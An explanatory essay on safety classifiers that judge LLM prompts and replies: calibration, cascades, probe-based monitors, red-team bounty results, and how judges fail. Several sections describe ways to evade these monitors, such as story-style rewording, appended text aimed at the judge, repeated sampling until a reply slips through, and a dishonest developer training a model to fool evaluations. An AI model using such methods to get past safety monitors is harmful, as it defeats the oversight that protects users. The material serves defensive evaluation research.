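A threshold that suits today's traffic can become wrong even if the judge doesn't change. Suppose the judge is calibrated for a base rate of 0.1%, and a wave of attacks raises the rate to 1%. A score that used to mean a 10% chance of being unsafe now means a 53% chance. If the operator instead keeps the flag rate fixed at 0.1%, the judge can catch at most a tenth of the harmful texts when 1% of the traffic is harmful. A system that adjusts its own threshold to hold the flag rate steady would raise the threshold during an attack,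 when it should probably lower it.

A new policy changes which texts count as unsafe, so the old labels may no longer apply. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that the company often starts a new model with stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns about the risks in production. After each adjustment, someone has to relabel at least the affected texts before using them to set a threshold.

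A prompted judge also needs a new check after small changes to its instructions. Hu tested four general models on three benchmarks to see whether such changes affected which error was more common, false alarms or misses. Rewording the policy changed the more common error in one of 12 cases, while swapping the letters of the two answer options changed it in four, all with Gemma or OLMo.

Changing the answering model can matter just as much for a judge that scores responses. Liu and colleagues compared the judges on replies from ten models to disguised harmful prompts. Llama Guard's ECE was 10.5% on replies from Llama 2 and 49.4% on replies from Solar. WildGuard's was 9.2% on replies from Qwen and 37.3% on replies from Koala. Splitting the data by model left fewer replies in each group, which tends to inflate ECE, but that alone is unlikely to explain differences this large. The team suggests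 that guard models trained on one model's replies do worse on other models' replies. Llama Guard was trained on replies from versions of Llama.

To recalibrate, an operator needs fresh labels on texts from the product itself. A random sample is inefficient when harm is rare, since 10,000 texts with a base rate of 0.1% contain only about ten unsafe ones. A better method is to label most of the high-scoring texts and a smaller random share of the rest, then weight the results. If reviewers label one in 100 of the low-scoring texts, each unsafe text they find there represents about 100 unsafe texts. Labelling only the flagged texts would take less work, but the operator could then estimate the judge's precision and not how much it misses.

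## Combining judges: cascades, ensembles and shared mistakes

Moving a single judge's threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Adding a second judge can reduce both, but only if the two judges get different texts wrong. Two copies of the same model would give every text the same score, so the second copy would only add compute.

### Flag if any judge flags, or only if all do

Suppose two judges, A and B, each miss 20% of unsafe texts and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones. The operator can block a text if either judge flags it (the "any" rule) or only if both do (the "all" rule).

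Under the "any" rule, an unsafe text gets through only if both judges miss it. If their errors are independent, this happens to 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of unsafe texts. If the judges miss exactly the same texts, the figure is still 20%. A safe text causes a false alarm if at least one judge flags it. With f_A and f_B as the two false positive rates, the system's error rates are:

misses = P(both miss)

false alarms = f_A + f_B − P(both wrongly flag)

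The subtraction is needed because f_A + f_B counts a text twice if both judges wrongly flag it. If the judges' errors are independent, the combined false alarm rate is 5% + 5% − 0.25% = 9.75%.

The "all" rule swaps the two formulas. One miss is now enough to let an unsafe text through, while a false alarm requires both judges to be wrong. With m_A and m_B as the two false negative rates:

misses = m_A + m_B − P(both miss)

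false alarms = P(both wrongly flag)

If the judges' errors are independent, the system misses 20% + 20% − 4% = 36% of unsafe texts and wrongly flags 0.25% of safe ones. An operator with three such judges could also use a majority vote, as Indira Saravanan and Fraser did when they counted unsafe responses.

| Rule | Misses, independent errors | Misses, identical errors | False alarms, independent errors | False alarms, identical errors |
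|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 20% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Either of two | 4% | 20% | 9.75% | 5% |
| Both of two | 36% | 20% | 0.25% | 5% |
| At least two of three | 10.4% | 20% | 0.7% | 5% |

Only the majority vote improves on a single judge in both respects, and it loses the whole advantage if the judges make identical errors.

Real judges fall somewhere between the two extremes. For two judges with the same miss rate m, and a correlation of ρ between their misses:

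P(both miss) = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

If each judge misses 20% of unsafe texts (m = 20%), the "any" rule misses 4% when ρ is 0, 12% when it is 0.5 and 20% when it is 1. An operator can estimate this combined miss rate by running both judges on the same labelled unsafe texts and measuring the share both miss. Multiplying the two published miss rates usually gives too low an estimate because it assumes the judges' mistakes are independent, while some texts are hard for every judge.

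The "any" rule catches more harm partly because it flags more of everything. To compare a combination with a single judge fairly, the operator should set the thresholds so that both flag the same share of ordinary traffic. Cunningham and colleagues did this in most of their tests, setting each judge or combination to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

Some software lets operators write such rules themselves. *vLLM Semantic Router* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system that directs each request to one of several models. The operator combines thirteen types of signal with AND, OR and NOT, including keyword matches, the user's identity and a jailbreak detector. An operator could therefore use the "any" rule for anonymous users and the "all" rule for verified staff. The signals that need a neural network take 10 to 120 milliseconds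 each. The system runs them in parallel, so a second judge adds little delay unless it is slower than the first, but it still needs the same amount of computation.

### Escalate, then decide

A cascade avoids most of that computation by running a judge that needs little compute on every text and a more compute-intensive judge only on texts that look suspicious. In the simplest version, the second judge alone decides whether to block the escalated texts, so the system blocks a text only if the first judge escalates it and the second flags it. This is the "all" rule with a much lower threshold for the first judge, which therefore misses very few unsafe texts but escalates many safe ones.

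Let p be the share of unsafe texts that the cheap judge fails to escalate, and q the share of escalated unsafe texts that the costlier judge misses. Let e be the share of safe texts that the cheap judge escalates, and g the share of those that the costlier judge flags. Then:

misses = p + (1 − p) × q

false alarms = e × g

Suppose the first judge escalates 98% of unsafe texts and 10% of safe ones, and the second, like judges A and B, misses 20% of unsafe texts and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If their errors are independent, the cascade misses 2% + 98% × 20% = 21.6% of unsafe texts and wrongly flags 10% × 5% = 0.5% of safe ones. The false alarm rate is probably too low, because the second judge is more likely to flag a safe text that the first has escalated than other safe texts. The second judge's false alarm rate on escalated texts, g, will therefore usually be above 5%.

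The cascade can't catch an unsafe text once the cheap judge passes it, so the 2% would remain even if the costlier judge were perfect. The cascade also can't miss fewer unsafe texts than the costlier judge would alone at the same threshold, because every block needs that judge's agreement. The operator gains lower costs and fewer false alarms. Having fewer false alarms lets the operator lower the costlier judge's threshold and catch more unsafe texts.

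The average computing cost per text is:

cost = cost of cheap judge + share escalated × cost of costlier judge

In Cunningham and colleagues' first cascade, the first judge used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. The cascade therefore used about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second judge on everything. The first judge accounted for about 77% of that total, so the best way to save more was to find a first judge that used even less compute.

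The first judge in a cascade can also look for a topic instead of an attack. For GPT-5, OpenAI used a fast classifier to check whether a text was about biology. If it was, a second judge that required more compute examined it. A topic is probably easier to recognise than an attack, but this design will also escalate nearly all harmless text on the topic, such as a biology student's questions.

### From a pair of judges to a probe cascade

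Anthropic trains its judges, called Constitutional Classifiers, on synthetic text generated from a written policy it calls a "constitution". Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly restricted chemical weapons. The first generation reduced the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%.

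Cunningham and colleagues replaced separate judges for prompts and replies with a single "exchange judge" that reads both, because the separate judges missed harm that was visible only from both sides of an exchange. Their standard prompt judge worked well on whole exchanges without special training. But the old reply judge was a smaller model, so using the larger one throughout increased computation by 50%.

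The team then built the cascade with two classifiers that both read the whole exchange. They set the cheaper judge's threshold low enough to escalate the vast majority of attacks that Anthropic's own testers had collected. This system cost 5.4 times less to run than the single exchange judge. Much of the saving came from updating the more expensive judge, whose new version was already three times cheaper when run alone.

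The latest design replaces the cheap classifier with a probe. The probe scores every exchange as the answering model writes, and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. The system then combines the two logits:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Each z is a single number, positive if the judge leans towards "unsafe" and negative if it leans towards "safe". It works like the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits in a guard model. The score is 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

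Suppose the probe gives an exchange a logit of 3 and the classifier gives it −1. The combined logit is 1.65 − 0.45 = 1.2, a score of 0.77. With a threshold of 0.5 for each judge and for the combination, the "any" rule and the weighted average would both flag the exchange, but the "all" rule would pass it. If the logits were 1 and −3 instead, the weighted average would be −0.8 and would pass the exchange, but the "any" rule would still flag it. Averaging gives a judge more influence when its logit is further from zero, while the "any" and "all" rules use only whether each judge's score passes the threshold.

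Because the classifier no longer decides alone, this cascade can catch some unsafe exchanges that the classifier would have passed, but only if the probe escalates them.

### How the probe works

For every token, the answering model computes activations in each of its layers. The probe joins the activations from all layers into one long list, a_t, and computes a weighted sum:

z_t = u · a_t + b

Training has to find only the weights u and the constant b. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running a separate model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many. Probes that read fewer layers let more attacks through than probes that read every layer.

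A probe that scores every token has many chances to raise a false alarm, just as a judge does when it checks many documents. If a single high score could stop a reply, a long harmless reply would be at greater risk than a short one. The team therefore averaged the logits over the last 16 tokens during training:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + ... + z_{t−15}) / 16

If one token has a logit of 8 and the fifteen before it each have a logit of −2, the average is about −1.4 and the exchange passes. Without averaging, that one token would score above 0.999. A harmful reply should produce high logits for many tokens in a row. Windows much shorter or much longer than 16 tokens worked less well. The live system uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because it then has to store only one number between tokens instead of sixteen.

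Training also has to deal with labels that apply to a whole exchange. Imagine two exchanges with the same harmless opening, one of which later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% throughout the shared opening, because half of the labels attached to it say "unsafe". The team instead gave each token's error a weight that grows with the probe's own averaged logit:

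weight_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ exp(z̄ / τ)

The sum covers all the scored tokens in the exchange. The team set τ to 1, so a token with an averaged logit of 3 counts about 1,100 times as much as one with −4. The probe is barely penalised for scoring the opening of an unsafe exchange as harmless, provided it detects the harm when it appears, but it is penalised heavily for a confident false alarm anywhere in a safe exchange. This suits a live system, where one flag cuts off the rest of the reply.

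The team tested these choices on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from people who had tried to get information about weapons out of a model. No judge had been trained on any exchanges from these people. Averaging and weighting each lowered the share of successful attacks, and using both worked best. At the same refusal rate on WildChat, the probe did better than the earlier cascade's lower-compute classifier and almost as well as its higher-compute one. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, which suggests that its scores depend partly on a request's subject.

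The recorded attacks targeted other systems, so this test can't show how well the probe would work against attackers who adapt to it. The team also counted an attack as stopped if the judge flagged it at any point in the reply, even after harmful text had appeared. They note that this may make the judges look better than they are.

### Why a probe and a classifier make different mistakes

If one of two external classifiers misclassifies a text, the other is likely to as well. Both are language models that read the text from scratch, and Anthropic trained them on the same examples.

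To answer a request, the answering model has to infer what the user wants, and its activations should contain some of that information. A probe that reads them may therefore detect harm in an exchange that looks innocent to an outside reader. Anthropic also argues that an attacker will find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activations than its final output. The classifier is a full language model, so it can interpret the text in more complex ways than the probe's weighted sum can, which may be why it flags ordinary science less often.

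Cunningham and colleagues compared how the judges ranked the recorded attacks by how suspicious they seemed. The two classifiers' rankings were more alike than those of the probe and the more compute-intensive classifier. This is only indirect evidence that the probe and that classifier share fewer mistakes, because two judges can rank texts differently and still miss the same ones at a given threshold.

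The attack success rates are more direct evidence. Averaging the logits of the probe and the more compute-intensive classifier stopped considerably more attacks than either did alone, while averaging those of the two classifiers helped only modestly. The team chose the best weights for each pair on the same attacks it used for testing, which slightly inflates every combination's results. But equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the more compute-intensive classifier, so that gain doesn't depend on careful tuning.

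These results support the claim that the probe's mistakes differ from the classifier's, but they don't show why. The team trained the probe on examples scored by another Anthropic classifier, so the probe may have inherited some of that classifier's mistakes. Researchers could look for the cause by training a probe on a second model's activations as it reads the same exchanges. If this probe complemented the classifier equally well, the answering model's own understanding would not explain the difference.

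### What the four systems cost and how much they refused

Cunningham and colleagues report computing costs relative to their own version of the original pair:

| System | Computing cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of judges | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange judge | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe cascade | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The probe cascade uses about 1/29 as much compute as the pair and 1/43 as much as the exchange judge. Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. This fits the table, since the original classifiers added 23.7%, and 3.5% of that is about 0.8%.

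The probe cascade's refusal rate of 0.05% is about 32% lower than the pair's rate of 0.073% in the newer paper's table. Anthropic describes the drop as 87% because it compares the 0.05% with 0.38%, a figure from the January 2025 paper on the original system. The cascade refused more than the two designs that came just before it. These differences are hard to interpret, because the team measured the systems at different times and people's requests may have changed in between.

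Anthropic also calls the 0.05% a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the paper defines it as the share of all queries, harmful or not, that the system would have refused. Because those queries were unlabelled, the figure sets only an upper limit on the false positive rate. Assuming that nearly all traffic is safe, that rate was about 0.05% if every flagged query was harmless and about 0.025% if half were.

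An average refusal rate over all traffic also doesn't show which users are refused most often. The probe flags harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers do, so a chemist may see a refusal rate far above one in 2,000. The classifier should remove many of these false alarms, since only about one in 110 escalated exchanges ended in a refusal. Anthropic would need to report a separate rate for scientific users to show how many remain.

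### What the red-teaming counts can support

For each system, Anthropic offered outsiders a top reward of $25,000 to $35,000 for getting the guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team counted an attack as a high-risk failure if the model gave sufficiently detailed answers to at least six.

Such failures were rare, so chance has a large effect on the counts, which an exact Poisson interval can measure. The upper end of a 95% interval is the failure rate that would give a 2.5% chance of seeing the observed count or fewer, and the lower end is the rate that would give a 2.5% chance of seeing that count or more. If the probe cascade really failed 28 times per million attempts, 198,000 attempts would produce 5.6 failures on average, and testers would find one or none only 2.5% of the time.

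| System | Failures | Attempts | Failures per million attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair of judges | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange judge | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Probe cascade | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

All four intervals overlap. The probe cascade has the lowest rate, and Cunningham and colleagues describe its results as the strongest of the four, but one failure is too few to support that ranking. If the probe cascade and the pair were equally easy to break, a result at least this favourable to the probe cascade would occur about 15% of the time.

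The systems may still differ in strength even though their intervals overlap. The three newer designs all judge the whole exchange, and together they had 8 failures in 993,000 attempts, less than half the pair's rate. If the true rates were the same, a gap at least this large in favour of the newer designs would occur about 4.5% of the time. This is moderate evidence that judging the whole exchange helps, but it gives almost no indication of which of the three is best.

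The real uncertainty is larger than even these intervals show, because the calculations treat every attempt as independent. A tester who is close to a working attack sends many similar prompts, while other testers may send thousands with no chance of success.

The conditions also changed between campaigns. The pair guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two systems guarded Claude Opus 4, and the probe cascade guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the two cascades, the team replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers practice questions with the grading criteria, which probably made it easier to succeed. The team also reduced the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions, so testers had less reason to submit an attack that worked on only six. These changes could affect the results in different directions, and their combined effect is unknown.

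Testers found four attacks that got answers to all eight questions past the pair, after an average of 27 hours of work by their own estimate, and one that did so against the exchange judge after 100 hours. They found none against either cascade, despite an estimated 1,736 hours of work on the probe cascade. But experts outside the reward programme did find such attacks on the cascade of two classifiers, using automated tools and a lot of effort. So when paid testers find no such attack, that is weak evidence that none exists.

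The firmest conclusion is that Anthropic made its judges about 29 times cheaper to run. The tests gave no sign that the judges became easier to break. They were too small to rule out a modest loss, but a system that failed ten times as often as the pair would almost certainly have failed far more than once.

The team also learned that faults in the software around the judges could let attacks through. A cascade has more connections that can fail this way, such as the step that sends an escalated exchange to the classifier, so developers need to test the whole system as well as each judge.

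### GuardChain: when the cheap judge is confidently wrong

*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes GuardChain, a cascade built from much simpler parts. It is designed to screen prompts for jailbreaks mostly on ordinary processors, without the expensive graphics chips that language models need. GuardChain first checks each prompt against a list of text patterns. A small classifier called LightGBM then scores the remaining prompts using the frequencies of words and short strings of characters. If the score is between 0.35 and 0.65, the prompt goes to Mamba, a neural network with 130 million parameters.

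Unlike the cheap judges in Anthropic's cascades, LightGBM can also block a prompt without consulting the larger model. This changes the formulas:

misses = unsafe texts that the cheap stages pass + unsafe texts that they escalate and the larger model passes

false alarms = safe texts that the cheap stages block + safe texts that they escalate and the larger model flags

The larger model can correct neither kind of confident mistake.

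Majhi and colleagues justify the design partly by how little the errors of different judges overlap. On 5,924 prompts from familiar sources, 23% of the errors overlapped between Mamba and another small classifier based on word frequencies. That is much more than chance would produce, although the team concludes that the two fail on disjoint inputs. The classifiers were wrong on 3.8% and 4.2% of the prompts. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about nine prompts, or about 2% of the prompts that either got wrong. If the 23% is also a share of the prompts that either got wrong, both were wrong on about 89. This gives a correlation of about 0.35, so the errors are clearly related, though far from identical.

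In principle, that leaves plenty to gain, because on most of the prompts that one classifier got wrong, the other was right. But a cascade can use the difference only if the cheap judge is unsure when it is wrong. On the familiar prompts, GuardChain did worse than its parts:

| System | F1, familiar prompts | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM alone | 96.8% | 49 ms |
| Mamba alone | 96.0% | 24 ms |
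| Patterns and LightGBM | 90.9% | 32 ms |
| GuardChain, all three stages | 91.1% | 33 ms |

Most of the loss came from the list of patterns, which settled 18% of the prompts before either model ran. If every match led to a block, the fall in F1 implies that the system blocked at least about 470 of the 2,756 safe prompts, compared with 68 for LightGBM alone. Mamba received only 1.9% of the prompts, too few to offset much of the loss. GuardChain was also slower than Mamba alone, so its advantage is cheaper hardware. The team estimates that LightGBM costs $2.77 per million prompts and Mamba $6.80, based on Amazon's list prices and timings from the team's own machines.

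The difference was much larger on attacks from five sources that the team had kept out of LightGBM's training data. Of 3,196 such attacks, the patterns caught one, LightGBM caught another 888, and Mamba caught 397 of those that LightGBM escalated. GuardChain missed the other 1,910, or 60%, while Mamba alone missed only 2.5%. The attacks used words that were rare or absent in the unsafe prompts in LightGBM's training data. LightGBM scored most of them below 0.35, outside the uncertain range, so GuardChain passed them without running Mamba, which would probably have caught them.

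Mamba's own result needs some caution. The test included only 100 safe prompts, and Mamba wrongly flagged about 42 of them, while GuardChain flagged 7. Mamba may also have seen similar attacks in training, because the team tested one trained version of it on both the familiar and the unfamiliar prompts, and the familiar set drew on all nine sources. Such exposure can make a large difference to the score. Gemma, a larger model the team also trained, had an F1 of 79.5% on the unfamiliar attacks when its training data excluded their sources and 99.7% when it included them.

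GuardChain's F1 on the unfamiliar set rose from 47.8% to 57.3% when LightGBM escalated prompts scoring 0.35–0.65 instead of 0.45–0.55. F1 on the familiar prompts hardly changed. But even with a wider range, LightGBM escalates an unfamiliar attack only if it gives the attack a middling score.

An operator could instead use attacks to choose the escalation threshold, as Anthropic did, and lower it until nearly all of a varied collection of attacks reaches the second judge. The collection should include sources that the first judge never saw in training, because LightGBM's results on familiar prompts did not predict how many new attacks it would pass. The operator could also send the second judge a small random sample of the texts that the first judge passes. If the second judge flags many of them, the first has probably started to miss a new kind of attack.

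## How judges fail on unfamiliar and adversarial text

A judge that does well on its developer's test set can still do badly on other text. The text may be in a style that was rare in the judge's training data, or come from an unfamiliar answering model. An attacker may have shaped it to mislead the judge. A researcher may have generated thousands of replies and kept the ones with the highest scores, which also selects replies that the judge scored too high by mistake.

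### Harmless changes of style

Eiras and colleagues measured how the style of a reply affects the HarmBench classifier, ShieldGemma, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. They used 50 unsafe and 50 safe replies, labelled by three people. A Mistral model rewrote each reply as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. A person who hadn't seen the original labels gave the rewritten replies the same label at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting hardly changed how harmful they seemed to a reader.

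The story style hurt the judges most. The HarmBench classifier's false negative rate rose from 12% to 36% and ShieldGemma's from 50% to 70%, so they missed 12 and 10 more of the 50 unsafe replies. Increases that large are unlikely to be chance. WildGuard missed five more, which is weaker evidence of an effect. Llama Guard 3 missed one fewer but flagged three more of the safe replies. Bulleted lists improved every judge's accuracy, but only by one or two replies in 100. Perhaps the judges had learned to associate harm with the usual layout of a harmful answer, such as a list of steps, which a story hides.

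Rewording harmless text can also change a judge's verdict. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) gives the example of a guard model that assigned a 2% probability of harm to "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" and 59% to "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations". Both are refusals, and the word "unsafe" probably raised the second score.

The same study tested six guard models on paraphrases of many texts. Of the texts that a model had confidently classified as unsafe, between 36% and 75% had at least one paraphrase that it classified as safe. Of the texts that it had confidently classified as safe, fewer than 1% had a paraphrase that it classified as unsafe. Some of the changes from unsafe to safe were probably correct, because a few of the published paraphrases are clearly milder than the originals. A small language model wrote the paraphrases and checked that they kept the meaning.

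Prompted judges have the same weakness. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), which describes an open-source library for testing them, reports that minor changes in formatting and wording affected their verdicts and that no configuration was robust in every test. The experiments on Wikipedia text showed that retrieved passages can also flip a verdict.

### A different answering model

Llama Guard's calibration varied greatly with the model that wrote the replies, and so does its agreement with people. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that take several turns of conversation, compared its verdicts with human labels for five answering models:

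| Answering model | Agreement with people | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 92.6% | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 77.9% | 0.53 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 79.2% | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek (7B) | 77.2% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 79.2% | 0.12 |

Cohen's kappa measures how far the agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a person and a judge each call 90% of replies unsafe at random, they will agree on 82% of them. A kappa of 0 means they agree no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means they always agree.

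The kappas exaggerate the differences between some of the models. Llama Guard agreed with people equally often on replies from GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3, but the kappas are 0.34 and 0.12 because the mix of labels makes chance agreement about 69% for GPT-4.1 mini and 76% for Qwen3. Only Llama 3.1 stands out on both raw agreement and kappa, which fits the earlier suggestion that Llama Guard does best on replies from its own family of models.

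### Text shaped to mislead the judge

A language model processes the text it has to judge the same way it processes its instructions, so the text can influence the verdict directly. An attacker can keep the harmful content and add words that look like instructions to the judge, or that make the whole text resemble the safe examples in the judge's training data. An attacker who has the judge's weights, or can query it many times, can search for changes to the rest of the text that lower the judge's score.

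Eiras and colleagues altered the same 100 replies in three ways, each of which only added text. The last column gives each judge's false negative rate under the alteration that worked best against it.

| Judge | Original replies | Story style | Most effective alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 24% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 28% |
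| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 100% |

WildGuard classified all 50 unsafe replies as safe under two of the three alterations. The paper's abstract attributes this failure to "some judges", but WildGuard was the only one of the four whose false negative rate reached 100%. It had been the most accurate judge on the original replies, so high accuracy on ordinary text did not indicate resistance to attack. The HarmBench classifier resisted the three alterations best, but a more extreme version of one raised its false negative rate to 94%.

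One alteration reduced the accuracy of Atla's Selene Mini, a general judge, from 89% to 10%. The judge mislabeled 90% of both the safe and the unsafe replies, so swapping its two labels would have made it about 90% accurate again. The added text seems to have caused the judge to mix up the labels rather than fail to detect the harm.

These rates describe the judges alone. In a running product, a user controls only the prompt, so they would have to get the answering model to include the misleading text in its reply. The team thinks this is feasible for some models but didn't test it. In an evaluation, a dishonest developer could train the answering model to add such text to every reply.

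### Selection by the judge's own score

Mistakes can accumulate even when nobody tries to mislead the judge. Many attacks generate a large number of replies to one request and count as successful if the judge flags any of them. Even if every reply is harmless, the chance that the judge wrongly flags at least one grows with the number of replies, just as it does when a judge checks many documents.

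*Escaping Alignment* (2026) studies attacks that sample a model's replies repeatedly. On the 20 requests that were hardest to break, nearly all the replies that IBM's Granite flagged were false positives, which made up about 1.4% of all replies. At that rate, if errors are independent, a harmless model would appear to have failed 13% of the time after 10 replies and 76% of the time after 100. Over 10,000 replies, the judge would produce about 140 false flags.

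The rate of false flags also differs between requests, so an evaluator can't correct for them by subtracting one average rate from every result. Requiring two judges to agree helps but changes the findings considerably. For one small Qwen model, 2 requests never produced a successful attack according to the HarmBench classifier alone. That number rose to 23 when a second judge also had to agree that an attack had succeeded.

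Keeping only the reply with the highest score has a similar effect. A score reflects partly how harmful the reply is and partly the judge's error. If 1,000 replies are equally harmless, their scores differ only because of error, and the top score is the one with the largest upward error. Generating more such replies raises the top score without making any reply more harmful. An attack that uses the scores to guide its next attempts can increase this error further.

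When a judge is used as a gate, someone who keeps retrying a blocked request will eventually get a reply that the judge should have blocked, unless the system notices the repeated attempts.

### The "Coin Flip" audit

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, examined how judges perform when these problems occur together. They put 100 HarmBench requests to four models: Gemma 3 (1B), Llama 3.1 (8B), a 27B Gemma model and Qwen3 (32B). They used the plain requests and four published attacks. One attack made up to 10,000 attempts per request, and another used a judge's scores to guide its search.

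The researchers first ran a judge from StrongREJECT, another jailbreak benchmark, on all the replies. People then labelled 6,642 replies that it had scored above 0.5. They rated each from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 or more as harmful. The ratings measure willingness to help, so faulty instructions for a crime still count as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 replies themselves and hired people to label the rest. When they checked 90 of the hired workers' labels, they agreed with 95% on whether the reply was harmful.

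The team then tested four other judges: Aegis Guard, the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 3 and JailJudge, a judge designed for jailbreak evaluations. They selected 2,746 of the replies so that half were harmful for every pairing of attack and model, which means guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges' average accuracy was only slightly higher, and the paper gives it as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

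The judges' accuracy depended on the combination of attack and model. For example, on replies to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 and 58% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. Replies from the smaller models were slightly harder to judge on average. Accuracy also varied between categories of harm, and even more between individual requests.

### AUROC, and why a new threshold doesn't help

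A judge can have low accuracy because its threshold is in the wrong place. To rule this out, Schwinn and colleagues also measured AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, counting ties as half.

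Suppose three harmful replies score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.7 and 0.3. There are six ways to pair a harmful reply with a harmless one, and the harmful reply scores higher in four of them, so the AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67. Perfect separation gives 1, and random scores give about 0.5.

On Llama 3.1's replies, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack. At 0.5, a judge typically flags harmful and harmless replies at the same rate. A threshold that catches 80% of the harmful replies then also flags 80% of the harmless ones, and raising the threshold lowers both rates together.

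Even at 0.64, the judge separates harmful replies from harmless ones poorly. If the scores of the two groups follow bell curves of the same width, a judge that catches 80% of the harmful replies also flags about 63% of the harmless ones; at a false positive rate of 10%, it catches about 22% of the harmful replies. Temperature scaling wouldn't help, because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged.

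### What the audit does and doesn't measure

The paper concludes that judges perform only slightly better than a coin flip in adversarial evaluations. But the labelled replies are not typical, because the StrongREJECT judge had already flagged all of them. Most attempts to break a model end in a refusal or an irrelevant answer, which almost any judge can recognise as safe. The team left these out because labelling them would have used up the budget on cases where people and judges agree.

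This omission can lower AUROC dramatically. Imagine 10,000 replies, of which the first judge flags 1,000. Of the flagged replies, 220 are harmful and 780 are harmless, and the other 9,000 are plain refusals. Suppose a second judge ranks a harmful reply above a harmless flagged one 55% of the time, and above a refusal 99% of the time. Its AUROC on the flagged replies is 0.55. On all the replies it is:

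(780 × 0.55 + 9,000 × 0.99) / 9,780 = 0.95

A judge that looks useless in the audit could therefore look very good in an ordinary test. The real figure for all replies is unknown, partly because the audit also leaves out harmful replies that the StrongREJECT judge missed. Those replies may also be hard for other judges.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested the HarmBench classifier on 596 human-labelled replies and found a sensitivity of 97.4%, a precision of 83.5% and an accuracy of 90.1%, which imply a false positive rate of about 16%. These results are far better than chance, but they probably overstate the classifier's reliability, because HarmBench's developers collected the replies to validate it.

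The audit's percentages for harmful and harmless replies are probably swapped. The paper lists 1,437 harmful replies as 78% and 5,205 harmless replies as 22%, but by those counts 22% were harmful. The counts also fit the paper's report that the number of replies falls as the rating rises from 1 to 5.

The corrected percentage makes the finding about the StrongREJECT judge worse, since only about 22% of the labelled replies it flagged were harmful. These replies matter because an evaluation may count every one of them as a successful attack. Asking a second judge to check them would help very little. If that judge were right on 55% of the harmful replies and 55% of the harmless ones, the precision would rise from 22% to only about 25%.

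The audit is therefore good evidence that judges do poorly at separating harmful replies from harmless ones that look like compliance. It doesn't support the broader claim that they are correct about half the time on all the replies an attack produces.

### Judges that fail on the same replies

Schwinn and colleagues also tested whether the judges' errors overlap. They measured a judge's accuracy on the replies that the other three had all misjudged. For three of the judges, accuracy fell from 54%, 59% and 51% on the full balanced set to 17%, 30% and 23% on these replies. If the errors had been independent, accuracy would not have changed. On replies that exactly one of the others had judged correctly, accuracy was between 34% and 45%.

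The same pattern could arise if the judges all tend to flag anything that isn't a refusal. Suppose each judge flags 90% of the harmful replies and 80% of the harmless ones, and their errors are otherwise independent. If half the replies are harmful, each judge is right 55% of the time. But when three judges are wrong about a reply, it is almost certainly harmless, so a fourth has only about a 20% chance of being right. Wrong human labels would also increase the overlap in errors, because every judge that gave the right answer would be counted as wrong.

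The paper also defines a concordance score, which is highest when all the judges agree and zero when they are evenly split. Agreement was a poor guide to accuracy, since on several requests the judges were nearly unanimous but mostly wrong. Their average scores didn't clearly match the human ratings either. Adding more judges of this type may therefore increase an evaluator's confidence without improving accuracy.

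### Corrected success rates and the audit's remedies

Multiplying each reported attack success rate by the judge's precision on that attack's replies gives an estimate of the rate without false flags. In the paper's main example, the attack that sampled thousands of replies had the highest success rate before this correction and the lowest after it.

The correction is rough. It ignores harmful replies that the judge missed, because nobody labelled them, and it treats each successful request as if it had only one flagged reply. If a request has ten flagged replies and each independently has a 22% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 1 − 0.78^10, or 92%. Multiplying by 22% would therefore understate the attack's success.

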